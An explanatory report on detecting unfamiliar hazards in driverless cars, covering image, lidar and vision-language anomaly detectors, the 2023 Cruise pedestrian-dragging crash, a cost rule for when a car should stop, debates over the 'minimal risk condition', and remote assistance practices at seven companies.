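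Detectors built on models trained to match images with text had the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Such a detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image as foreign if the other names account for too much of the total similarity. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a GPT language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which produced about 19,600 names. With this list, the best model wrongly accepted 51.3% of the foreign images. With a list of 5,000 general dictionary words, the same model wrongly accepted 68.9%, because the list was unlikely to contain the close relative shown in the image.

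They then gave the detector the correct names of the foreign objects, and the figure for the same model fell to 6.0%. This result complicates the argument of Li and colleagues. Models trained on huge collections of captioned images seem to have the features to tell many foreign objects apart, even if a classifier trained on a few classes does not. The detector mainly lacks a list of what to look for. A language model can write a much longer list than a team of engineers can, but to cover the accident in Phoenix, the list would have had to include something like "pickup towed backwards with its front wheels turned".

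## How well do these detectors work on the road?

A detector for driving has to locate a strange object, estimate its distance and determine whether it matters for the trip, not just label a whole image as unfamiliar. Researchers have built separate tests for driving, and the results depend heavily on which of these abilities a test measures.

### Unknown objects in camera images

Most of the image tests build on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with pixels labeled using 19 classes, such as road, car and pedestrian. A network learns those classes and is then tested on objects that belong to none of them.

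The two best-known tests are Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, and each has two parts. Fishyscapes Static has 1,000 Cityscapes images with foreign objects pasted in, and Fishyscapes Lost & Found has 275 photographs of real objects placed on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 photographs from the web, with strange objects anywhere in the scene, and 382 photographs of obstacles placed on nine streets.

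Scores on these tests have risen quickly. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that its detector of the same name reached an average precision of 93% on Lost & Found, compared with 40% for the older, simple softmax score. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are foreign, averaged over many thresholds. With the threshold set to catch 95% of foreign pixels, the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged fell from about 10% to 0.06%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 93% and a false alarm rate of 2.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's web photographs, using a detector that wasn't trained on foreign objects.

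These figures count pixels, so one large animal in the foreground can outweigh ten small boxes. In an image of two million pixels, a 2.9% false alarm rate means about 58,000 wrongly flagged pixels. They might form a harmless fringe around a real object or a false obstacle in the middle of the lane. Scores that count whole objects are much lower. One of these, the F1 score, combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. The detector in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) has an F1 score of 70% on the staged obstacles and only 49% on the web photographs.

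The photographs also come from people who looked for strange objects or placed them in the scene, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary street. None of the scores depends on what a car should do. On the web photographs, for example, a detector gets as much credit for finding a strange object beside the road as for finding one in the lane.

### Unknown objects in lidar data

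Lidar should help, because it measures an object's shape even if the software can't identify the object. To test this, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) mounted a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on a car for *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. For 68 of their 70 sequences, they placed an object such as a chair or a computer monitor on a quiet road and recorded the scene while driving at up to 50 km/h. They found the objects in the other two sequences on public roads.

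Detectors adapted from image research did badly. The best, a group of three networks, flagged 58% of ordinary laser points when set to catch 95% of those on foreign objects, and its average precision was only 5%. The task is hard partly because a scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen may belong to the object. The networks also gave wrong labels with high certainty. In one scene, a network labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle". That is a failure of novelty detection, but a car that made this mistake would probably still avoid driving into the chair.

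The lidar recorded objects up to 150 metres away, but Nekrasov and colleagues scored only those within 50 metres, because the labels in their main training set end there. A car braking moderately from 65 mph needs about 140 metres to stop, so even a perfect score would not show that a car could detect debris early enough on a freeway.

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces a detection method and more test scenes, made by adding synthetic objects to real scans. One reason for the new scenes is that the STU lidar has a much higher resolution than the sensors behind the usual training data, so a network may perform poorly because of the change of sensor as well as the strange objects. The new scenes avoid the change of sensor, but their synthetic objects may not reflect laser light as real ones do.

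### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model would drive in real scenes from Waymo's driving logs. They used fixed rules and a language model to search the logs for situations such as animals on the road, flooded streets and emergency vehicles blocking the way. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would cover about 1,200 miles of such scenes.

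The dataset has 4,021 scenes filmed by eight cameras. A model gets the images, the car's recent movement and a general direction, and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A proposal within a set distance of one of these paths gets that path's score. Beyond that distance the score falls quickly, though never below 4. At 25 mph or more, the limits at the three-second mark are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A proposal 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would score about 6.3 at that mark.

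Poutine, a vision-language model, averaged 7.99, the best score among the entries Xu and colleagues describe. A small image network with no language model averaged 7.54. The gap is less than half a point on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10, so a language model's extra knowledge helped only a little here.

This test has no lidar data, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the model proposes. It also doesn't measure whether the model detected anything unusual, so a model that brakes for a shadow just before a deer runs out would get full marks. Driving straight on when every rated path turns still earns a 4, so a good average can hide dangerous choices. Because the search rules relied on labels from Waymo's own software, a hazard that this software missed was less likely to get into the collection.

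### When every object is familiar

A truck carrying traffic lights is a problem for all the detectors described so far, because trucks and traffic lights are both familiar. A Tesla driving behind such a truck detected a stream of traffic lights coming towards it. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar things. A stop sign printed on a billboard is another example.

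They recreated both situations in a driving simulator, along with oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, one program listed the objects in view ("traffic light on a truck"), and a language model judged whether anything on the list might confuse the car. This monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies. Two conventional detectors, set to flag about 5% of normal driving, detected 30% and 48%.

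The 92% overstates how well the monitor works. The monitor wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary observations, and 46% in normal drives past working traffic lights. An anomaly also counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view. An anomaly in view for five seconds would give the monitor ten chances. In the drives with anomalies, the monitor wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary observations, and random alarms at that rate would catch 72% of such anomalies. The language model itself reasoned well when the researchers gave it a correct list of objects. It caught every anomaly, and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

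Most later monitors work directly from images. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe four aspects of a real driving photograph (the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects, and the weather and light) and then look for contradictions. They used this slow procedure to label about 10,000 photographs, then trained a small open model on them to give the answer in one step. On a balanced test set, the small model caught 90.8% of anomalies and classified 93.8% of all photographs correctly, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of normal ones. A Gemini model produced the initial test labels, and people then checked and corrected them, so some of the model's biases may remain.

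Results on video are much weaker. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on clips from practice material for the British driving theory test. The model caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal clips. The researchers' target was for at least 80% of alarms to be correct, but on video only 38% were. They count the target as met because 83% of alarms were correct in a separate test on photographs of road damage. But 79% of those photographs showed damage, so flagging every photograph would have done almost as well.

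### The delay

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measured how long such monitors take. GPT-4, queried over the internet and reasoning step by step, took about 19 seconds, in which a car at 15 mph travels 127 metres. They therefore split the work into two stages. A fast check turns the current scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored scenes that the robot handled well. If no stored scene is similar, a slower language model decides whether the difference is dangerous.

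The fast check took between 0.03 and 0.3 seconds, depending on the model. In simulated driving, the larger of two models caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, although it was given a correct list of objects. While the slow model is running, the robot keeps several escape routes open. In 500 simulated drone flights that allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer, the drone always reached the landing place the model chose. A drone that began planning its escape only after detecting the danger succeeded 15% of the time.

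Faster software has narrowed the gap since then. Runwal and colleagues cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second on one powerful graphics card, partly by limiting the model to a one-word answer. One method of compressing the model to four-bit numbers saved another 0.05 seconds but reduced the number of hazards it caught from 51 to 7.

### How Waymo uses a vision-language model

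Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a vehicle on fire to show how the company's vision-language model can help. The lanes around the vehicle may be physically clear, so a system that checks only for free space could keep driving. The vision-language model, which Waymo also trained on its own driving data, can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The full-size model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

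Waymo's account includes no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay, so outsiders can't compare this model with the published monitors. Waymo keeps the model in a supporting role because of concerns about reliability as well as speed. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument, since Tesla and other rivals rely more heavily on a single large network.

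Speed matters much less after a trip has ended. Another Waymo model, called the Critic, searches driving logs for poor driving, and the company uses what it finds to create training examples. The Critic could find a mistake that the car's software missed, but this would only help cars that encounter the same hazard later.

### What a small false alarm rate means for a fleet

Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February, at an average of 15 mph including stops. That comes to about 267,000 hours, or 960 million seconds. If each car checks its surroundings once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary scenes, the fleet will raise 960,000 false alarms a week, or 3.6 per hour of driving.

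The speed and the 0.1% are illustrative, but 0.1% is far better than the monitors above achieved. The 3% rate implied by Brusnicki and colleagues' results would produce about 29 million false alarms a week. But their photographs came from a collection of difficult scenes, so the rate on ordinary streets might be lower.

If the fleet met a truly novel hazard every 10,000 miles, it would meet 400 a week, and a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce 2,400 false alarms for each one. Reducing that to one false alarm per hazard would require a rate of one in 2.4 million checks. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need 7.2 million independent checks without a false alarm to show this with 95% confidence. At one check per second, that is 2,000 hours of driving, which a fleet of this size completes in little more than an hour. But consecutive seconds are too similar to count as independent checks, so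 the real requirement would be much higher. The published tests are far smaller. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms on the 180 normal clips in the video test would have shown only that its false alarm rate was probably below 1.7%.

There would be fewer interruptions than alarms, because a confusing billboard sets off an alarm every second until the car passes it. If each run of false alarms lasted ten seconds, there would be 96,000 interruptions a week. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would cut 960,000 alarms to about 960. But two images of the same billboard taken one second apart are nearly identical, so the real reduction would be much smaller. Waiting would also delay the response to a real hazard.

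How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does about them. A passenger would barely notice if the car eased off the accelerator four times an hour, but nobody would put up with a taxi that stopped in its lane that often.

### Should a detector ignore novelty that doesn't matter?

Some researchers would reduce false alarms by having detectors flag only novelty that changes what the system should do. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) argues that a robot's detector should ignore new colours and lighting but react when obstacles become more densely packed. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues more broadly that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole decision-making system rather than on one component.

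Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this idea to forecasts. Suppose the software predicts that a car in the next lane will go straight, and the car turns instead. The forecast is wrong either way, but it matters only if the other car turns towards the robotaxi. Their detector works in three steps:

1. The software samples many possible futures, say 100, and calculates a cost for each, which is higher if the robotaxi would come closer to a collision.
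2. A moment later, the detector calculates the cost of what actually happened.
3. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as, for example, 96 of the 100 predicted costs.

A car that turns away lowers the cost and does not trigger an alarm. The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planning software has already produced the samples. The detector has mathematical limits on its false alarm and miss rates, but the two limits always add up to 100%, so only one can be strict.

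Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, built a monitor that evaluates the car's action directly. A vision-language model takes a short video clip that ends before the outcome and outputs whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this output with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard counts as an anomaly, and so does driving over a fire hose lying full of water across the lane.

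This monitor was right on 83% of 235 computer-generated clips, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged each whole video in one step. A closely related version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, so for now it is a tool for reviewing drives afterwards.

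The main objection to this approach is that a monitor must identify the right action before it can tell whether novelty changes it. If it makes the same error about the scene as the car, it won't flag the car's mistake. In the San Antonio flood, the car slowed down and drove on. A monitor that had selected stopping as the right action would have raised an alarm, but one that had selected slowing down would not have. Detectors that wait for evidence that things are going worse than predicted avoid this problem, but the car may already be in the water by the time they raise an alarm.

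It is also hard to decide in advance which changes are harmless. New lighting may not matter to a robot with a laser sensor, but low sun can blind a camera. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) looks for changes in a scene's appearance as well as its meaning.

The argument seems right for alarms that interrupt a trip, but not for those that only save a recording. A car needn't stop for a sofa on the pavement, but engineers may want the footage because the next sofa could be in the lane. Sinha and colleagues' two-stage design allows for both kinds of alarm. In one flight, the fast check flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, and the language model correctly decided that the drone could land anyway.

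### Which detector would catch which failure?

No single detector covers every way a car can go wrong. Elhafsi and colleagues showed this by testing their language-model monitor on ordinary mistakes by the object recogniser, such as misclassified objects. The monitor caught 9% of them, while a conventional detector that estimates the recogniser's uncertainty caught 80%, with about as many false alarms.

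The table matches each type of failure with the detector most likely to flag it. The matches are estimates, because nobody has run these detectors on the recordings from the recalls.

| Failure | Example | Best-suited detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | A loose parade balloon | Image or lidar anomaly detector | Small or distant objects leave few pixels or laser points |
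| Strange arrangement | Traffic lights on a truck | Language or vision-language monitor | False alarms and delay |
| Wrong forecast | The articulated bus in San Francisco | Comparison of predicted and actual cost | Reacts only once the forecast is failing |
| Wrong action | The flooded road in San Antonio | Comparison of the car's action with the expected one | Too slow, and missed half the real hazards |
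| Wrong judgement of a familiar object | The utility pole in Phoenix | Probably none | Nothing in the scene looks unusual |
| No usable sensor data | Possibly the pit in Chongqing | None, unless other clues are visible | Every detector depends on the sensors |

A vision-language monitor might have flagged the towed pickup in Phoenix because it was being pulled backwards at an angle, and a cost comparison might have flagged it because it was not moving as predicted. The cost comparison also suits the bus case well, because the bus's visible braking contradicted the forecast. It is unknown whether the alarm would have left the robotaxi enough time to brake.

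The utility pole is the hardest case. Even a monitor that compares actions would probably have missed the error, because "continue", "slow down", "stop" and "wait" do not distinguish pulling over beside a pole from pulling over into it. An ordinary collision check would have prevented the crash if it had used a correct estimate of the pole's hardness, but no novelty detector can supply that estimate.

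## When is it safe for a driverless car to stop?

Detecting a hazard helps only if the car then responds safely, usually by stopping or pulling over. Either response can do harm in the wrong situation. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to leave the traffic lane.

### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two partly redacted investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman warns that the reports probably show the company in the best possible light.

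The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the curb, with a Nissan beside it. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then began to cross the far side of the intersection against the signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk and spends 2.6 seconds in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
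| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her, though it still detects her now and then. |
| −0.78 | The impact has thrown her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
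| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along, at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. |

The robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. It sped up because the software predicted that the woman would be out of its lane in time, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. When she landed in the robotaxi's lane, immediate braking would still have avoided contact. The software took about half a second to command it, and the car covered some 14 of the 21.5 feet in that time.

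By then the software was detecting only "occupied space" ahead. Cruise had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible pedestrian, so the car braked hard, which was a sensible response to something it could not identify.

The next decision caused the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that determines whether the car pulls over or stays where it is after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the subsystem misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and triggered a pullover. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to reduce danger and disruption after a crash, but the car carried it out with a person underneath.

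The car's sensors picked up signs that something was badly wrong. Its left side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car's body blocked its lidar's view of much of the area. The trapped front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph. This slip ended the pullover, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software did not attribute the slip to a person.

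Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks, although Cruise's chief executive had called the event extremely rare. The rate per mile is also the wrong number for deciding what a car should do after an impact, because once the car has hit something it presumes to be a pedestrian, there is a high chance that somebody is under or beside it.

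### Waiting for a human before moving

The car requested remote assistance after the crash but began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for an answer. For this situation, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) mainly proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving.

The timing supports him, because Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. They reported seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. A ten-second wait might therefore have prevented the dragging, and it would have done little harm on a city street at half past nine in the evening.

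Cruise chose a narrower remedy, updating the collision subsystem, and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still on October 2. The update may fix this misreading, but the subsystem could still misread a different collision. A rule to wait would be more robust if it relied on how the software had treated the object before the impact. The software had already treated the object as a possible pedestrian, so it would not have needed to determine afterwards which side of the car had hit her.

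Remote confirmation can also fail. Cruise first rated the crash as minor because its remote assistants had described it as a "minor collision", so a human who had watched the video might still have approved the pullover. The car also needs a default for when nobody answers, and after a possible injury it should stay still.

That default would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, which Cruise had reason to avoid. City emergency services had made dozens of complaints about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. Koopman suggests this criticism may have led the company to program such a quick pullover, though the redacted report does not give the reason. If he is right, Cruise's effort to keep cars from blocking roads worsened the opposite error, moving when a car should stay put.

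### Braking and stopping without need

Cruise's cars also braked when they should not have. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user came up quickly behind it and then hit it. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors could lose precision at such short range, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead unrelated to the road user behind. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, and recalled all 1,194 of its cars.

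Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to close the investigation. It argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That may be true, but Cruise selected the comparison data, and the filing does not include the rates. Eight collisions can't confirm or refute the claim without a mileage figure.

During that investigation, a Cruise car braked too late to avoid the woman in San Francisco. Koopman sees a trade-off between reacting quickly and not braking for false alarms. No public evidence shows that Cruise had made its cars slower to brake because of the investigation.

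Stopping in the wrong place can also cause harm without a crash, for example by delaying an ambulance. Axios reported in March 2026 that a confused Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*). A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Stopped Waymo cars also added to congestion during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that safety frameworks still focus on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping when the software is uncertain.

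Under California law, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official orders it to, according to the state's DMV. A car that stops at every unfamiliar scene could not comply.

### A rule for when to stop

Both kinds of error have a cost, so the car should stop only when the expected harm from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that continuing leads to harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the harm completely, continuing has an expected cost of *pH* and stopping costs *C*. The car should stop if

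*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. If the harm has a severity of 1,000 and a stop on a quiet street has a severity of 1, stopping is justified when the chance of harm is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If a stop in a fast lane has a severity of 50, the threshold is 50/1,000, or 5%.

The higher cost mostly reflects the risk of being hit from behind. A 5% chance of causing a rear-end crash that also costs 1,000 would account for the whole 50. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared must notice a stationary car from about 185 metres away to stop in time, compared with about 38 metres at 25 mph.

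Under this rule, the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute, a 0.1% chance that somebody is under the car is enough to justify waiting. After a collision with a presumed pedestrian, the chance is far higher than that.

A novelty alarm alone may not justify a stop. In the earlier fleet example, a detector raised 2,400 false alarms for every real hazard. Even if every real hazard would cause harm unless the car stopped, the chance of harm after any one alarm would be only about 0.04%, which is below the threshold for the quiet street.

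### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule has only two options, but a car can also slow down. Suppose slowing down in the fast lane costs 5 and prevents 60% of the expected harm. Its expected cost is then 5 + 400*p*, compared with 1,000*p* for continuing and 50 for stopping. Slowing is better than continuing when *p* exceeds about 0.8%, and stopping is better than slowing only above about 11%, more than double the simple rule's threshold for stopping.

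Slowing down also gives the car time to find out more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the object ahead is nearly harmless, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the chance of harm is 20%. The average chance of harm is 2.09%. If the car has to choose at once, only this average matters, and the car should continue because the average is below 5%.

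The choice changes if slowing down would reveal whether the object is harmless or dangerous. Continuing at speed has an expected loss of 20.9. Slowing down adds a loss of 5, after which the car continues past a harmless object (0.9 × 1) or stops for a dangerous one (0.1 × 50), for a total expected loss of 10.9. Slowing down helps only if the car uses what it learns. The car in San Antonio slowed for floodwater and then drove into it.

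Averaging can't help if the estimate is wrong. Software that has misread a scene may give a confident and very low value for *p*, and this is most likely in novel situations. The Cruise software did not recognise that a person was under the car, so using its estimate in the formula would probably have produced the same pullover. A fixed rule to stay still after hitting a possible pedestrian protects against this error because it does not depend on a new estimate.

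The harm done by stopping also depends on how long the car stops and what other cars do. Stopping in a traffic lane for five seconds may do almost no harm, while stopping for 20 minutes could block a bus route. Drivers can get around one stopped robotaxi, but perhaps not ten at the same intersection. Cars running identical software are likely to stop in clusters like this, so a stopping threshold that is sensible for one car can be too low for a fleet.

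Finally, somebody has to decide whose harm counts when a car stops. The company gets complaints and loses fares, but the patient in a delayed ambulance suffers far more. If the company counts only the harm to itself, its cars will stop too readily in front of ambulances.

### Does a stop in a traffic lane count?

A car that can't continue should reach a stopped state called the minimal risk condition, which may be in a traffic lane. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the J3016 standard, allows the car to stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or return to its base, depending on what has failed and on the conditions. In one of the standard's examples, a car on a freeway leaves the active lanes before stopping, but the standard does not require this.

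In a 2022 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, who wants a minimum standard, proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition leaves out the limits of the driving system, so it means stopping outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

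Smith gives three examples:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car can't reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane meets both definitions.
- A blizzard or a crash suddenly blocks a narrow road for everybody. Stopping in the lane again meets both definitions.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the software can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

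Smith's strongest argument concerns the standard's levels of automation. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop the system can manage counts as that condition, any system that reliably stops qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 has no purpose. After the San Francisco power cut, Smith repeated an earlier argument that a Waymo car would arguably be Level 3 if it simply paused in an active lane where a human driver would not.

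The text of J3016 supports an objection to Smith's argument. The standard defines terms and imposes no requirements, and it is meant to describe industry practice rather than prescribe it. On this view, regulators should decide where a car may stop. Smith's point about the levels is a good answer to this objection, because a definition that can't separate two of its own categories is also a poor description.

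Another argument against a minimum is that the best stop depends on the situation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault that pulls onto a highway's hard shoulder. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. Smith's scheme allows for the shuttle's stop but would probably count it as a failure of the driving system, though he accepts that such a failure need not deserve blame. He also concedes that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

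In the Cruise crash, Smith's minimum would not have required the car to pull over, since a person under the car is a good reason not to move. But the software did not recognise that someone was there, so it could not have applied the exception. A company under pressure to meet the minimum might program its cars to leave the lane sooner and repeat the mistake. The minimum would therefore work better as a way to classify and count failures than as an instruction to the car.

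The standard has not settled the question. According to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a joint revision in August 2023, and it is a committee draft. The published edition is still ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart to J3016. Smith wrote that he had argued for a minimum for four years and that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition". The new name would at least not imply that the remaining risk is minimal.

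Negotiators working on UN vehicle rules already use that name. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that the first global technical regulation on automated driving had won formal approval. During the drafting, GlobalAutoRegs summarised proposed guidance under which a car could stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, noted that the draft did not define an "unsafe stop location" or require companies to report stopping in one. If the final rules keep this gap, a company whose cars often stopped in dangerous places could still report no failures to reach the condition.

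### Which fallback suits which situation

The best fallback depends on what the car is doing when the problem arises. The table gives a reasonable default for each of four states and the main reasons to depart from it.

| State | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | Stay parked and ask for help | An emergency crew needs the space, or fire or floodwater is approaching |
| Moving slowly | Slow down, stop short of the hazard, then leave the lane if the way is clear | The car is in an intersection or blocking an emergency vehicle, and can safely clear the way |
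| On a freeway | Slow down gradually and stop on the shoulder or beyond the next exit | The road ahead is blocked, or the car can't steer or sense its way to the shoulder |
| After a collision | Stay still until a human confirms that nobody is under or close to the car | Fire or another immediate danger makes staying worse, or the car has clearly hit only debris |

A parked car can respond to weak warnings because waiting does little harm. If a late departure counts as 0.1 units of harm and the possible harm from leaving is still 1,000, waiting is justified when the chance of that larger harm is above 0.01%. The same novelty detector could therefore use a low alarm threshold while the car is parked and a much higher one for a full stop on a freeway.

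At low speed, a car can usually stop within a short distance and replan. It should pick a stopping place early, because a stop just before an intersection blocks fewer people than a stop inside it. Floodwater is a good reason to stop short even if drivers behind have to wait, because a car that drives in may not be able to get back out.

On a freeway, an immediate stop is justified mainly when continuing would almost certainly cause a crash. For a vaguer warning, such as an unfamiliar vehicle two lanes away, the car should increase its following distance and prepare to leave the road. Reaching the shoulder requires working sensors and a clear path, so the car needs to start pulling over before a developing fault takes away either one.

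The hardest case is a collision on a freeway, where staying still and moving are both dangerous. If the harm from staying in the lane is rated at 50 and the harm from moving with a person under the car at 1,000, the car should stay if there is more than a 5% chance that somebody is there. If the car hit a loose tyre that it had tracked until impact, the chance would probably be below 5%, and the car could pull onto the shoulder. If it hit an unidentified object that the software had treated as a possible pedestrian, the chance would be higher than 5%, so the car should stay where it is, switch on its hazard lights and call for help at once.

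## Can a remote human help a car that does not know what to do?

Several of these fallbacks end with a request for human help, which usually comes as advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who give human truckers information but leave the driving to them. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its assistants only answer requests.

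### How a request works at Waymo

Waymo's software may send a request to a remote assistant even when the car could confidently proceed alone, so a request does not always mean the car is stuck. Some requests are simple checks of whether the cabin is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. Each goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who answers it and returns to a general pool.

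In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". An exchange can also take several rounds. In the earlier example, the car held back from a suggested path because of a cyclist. Once the road had cleared, it reversed to make room, the assistant suggested merging again, and the car merged.

The Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, they had done this only in training.

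If the connection fails, the car is meant to find a place to pull over on its own. After a collision, it alerts a remote assistant within about a tenth of a second, but it pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. This conflicts with Koopman's proposal, made after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for confirmation before moving. Waymo mentions no exception for pedestrian collisions in its letter, although the software may have one.

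### What seven companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with later correspondence in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time, in milliseconds (ms), that a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant.

| Company | One-way delay | Where assistants work | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
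| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
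| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | United States | No |

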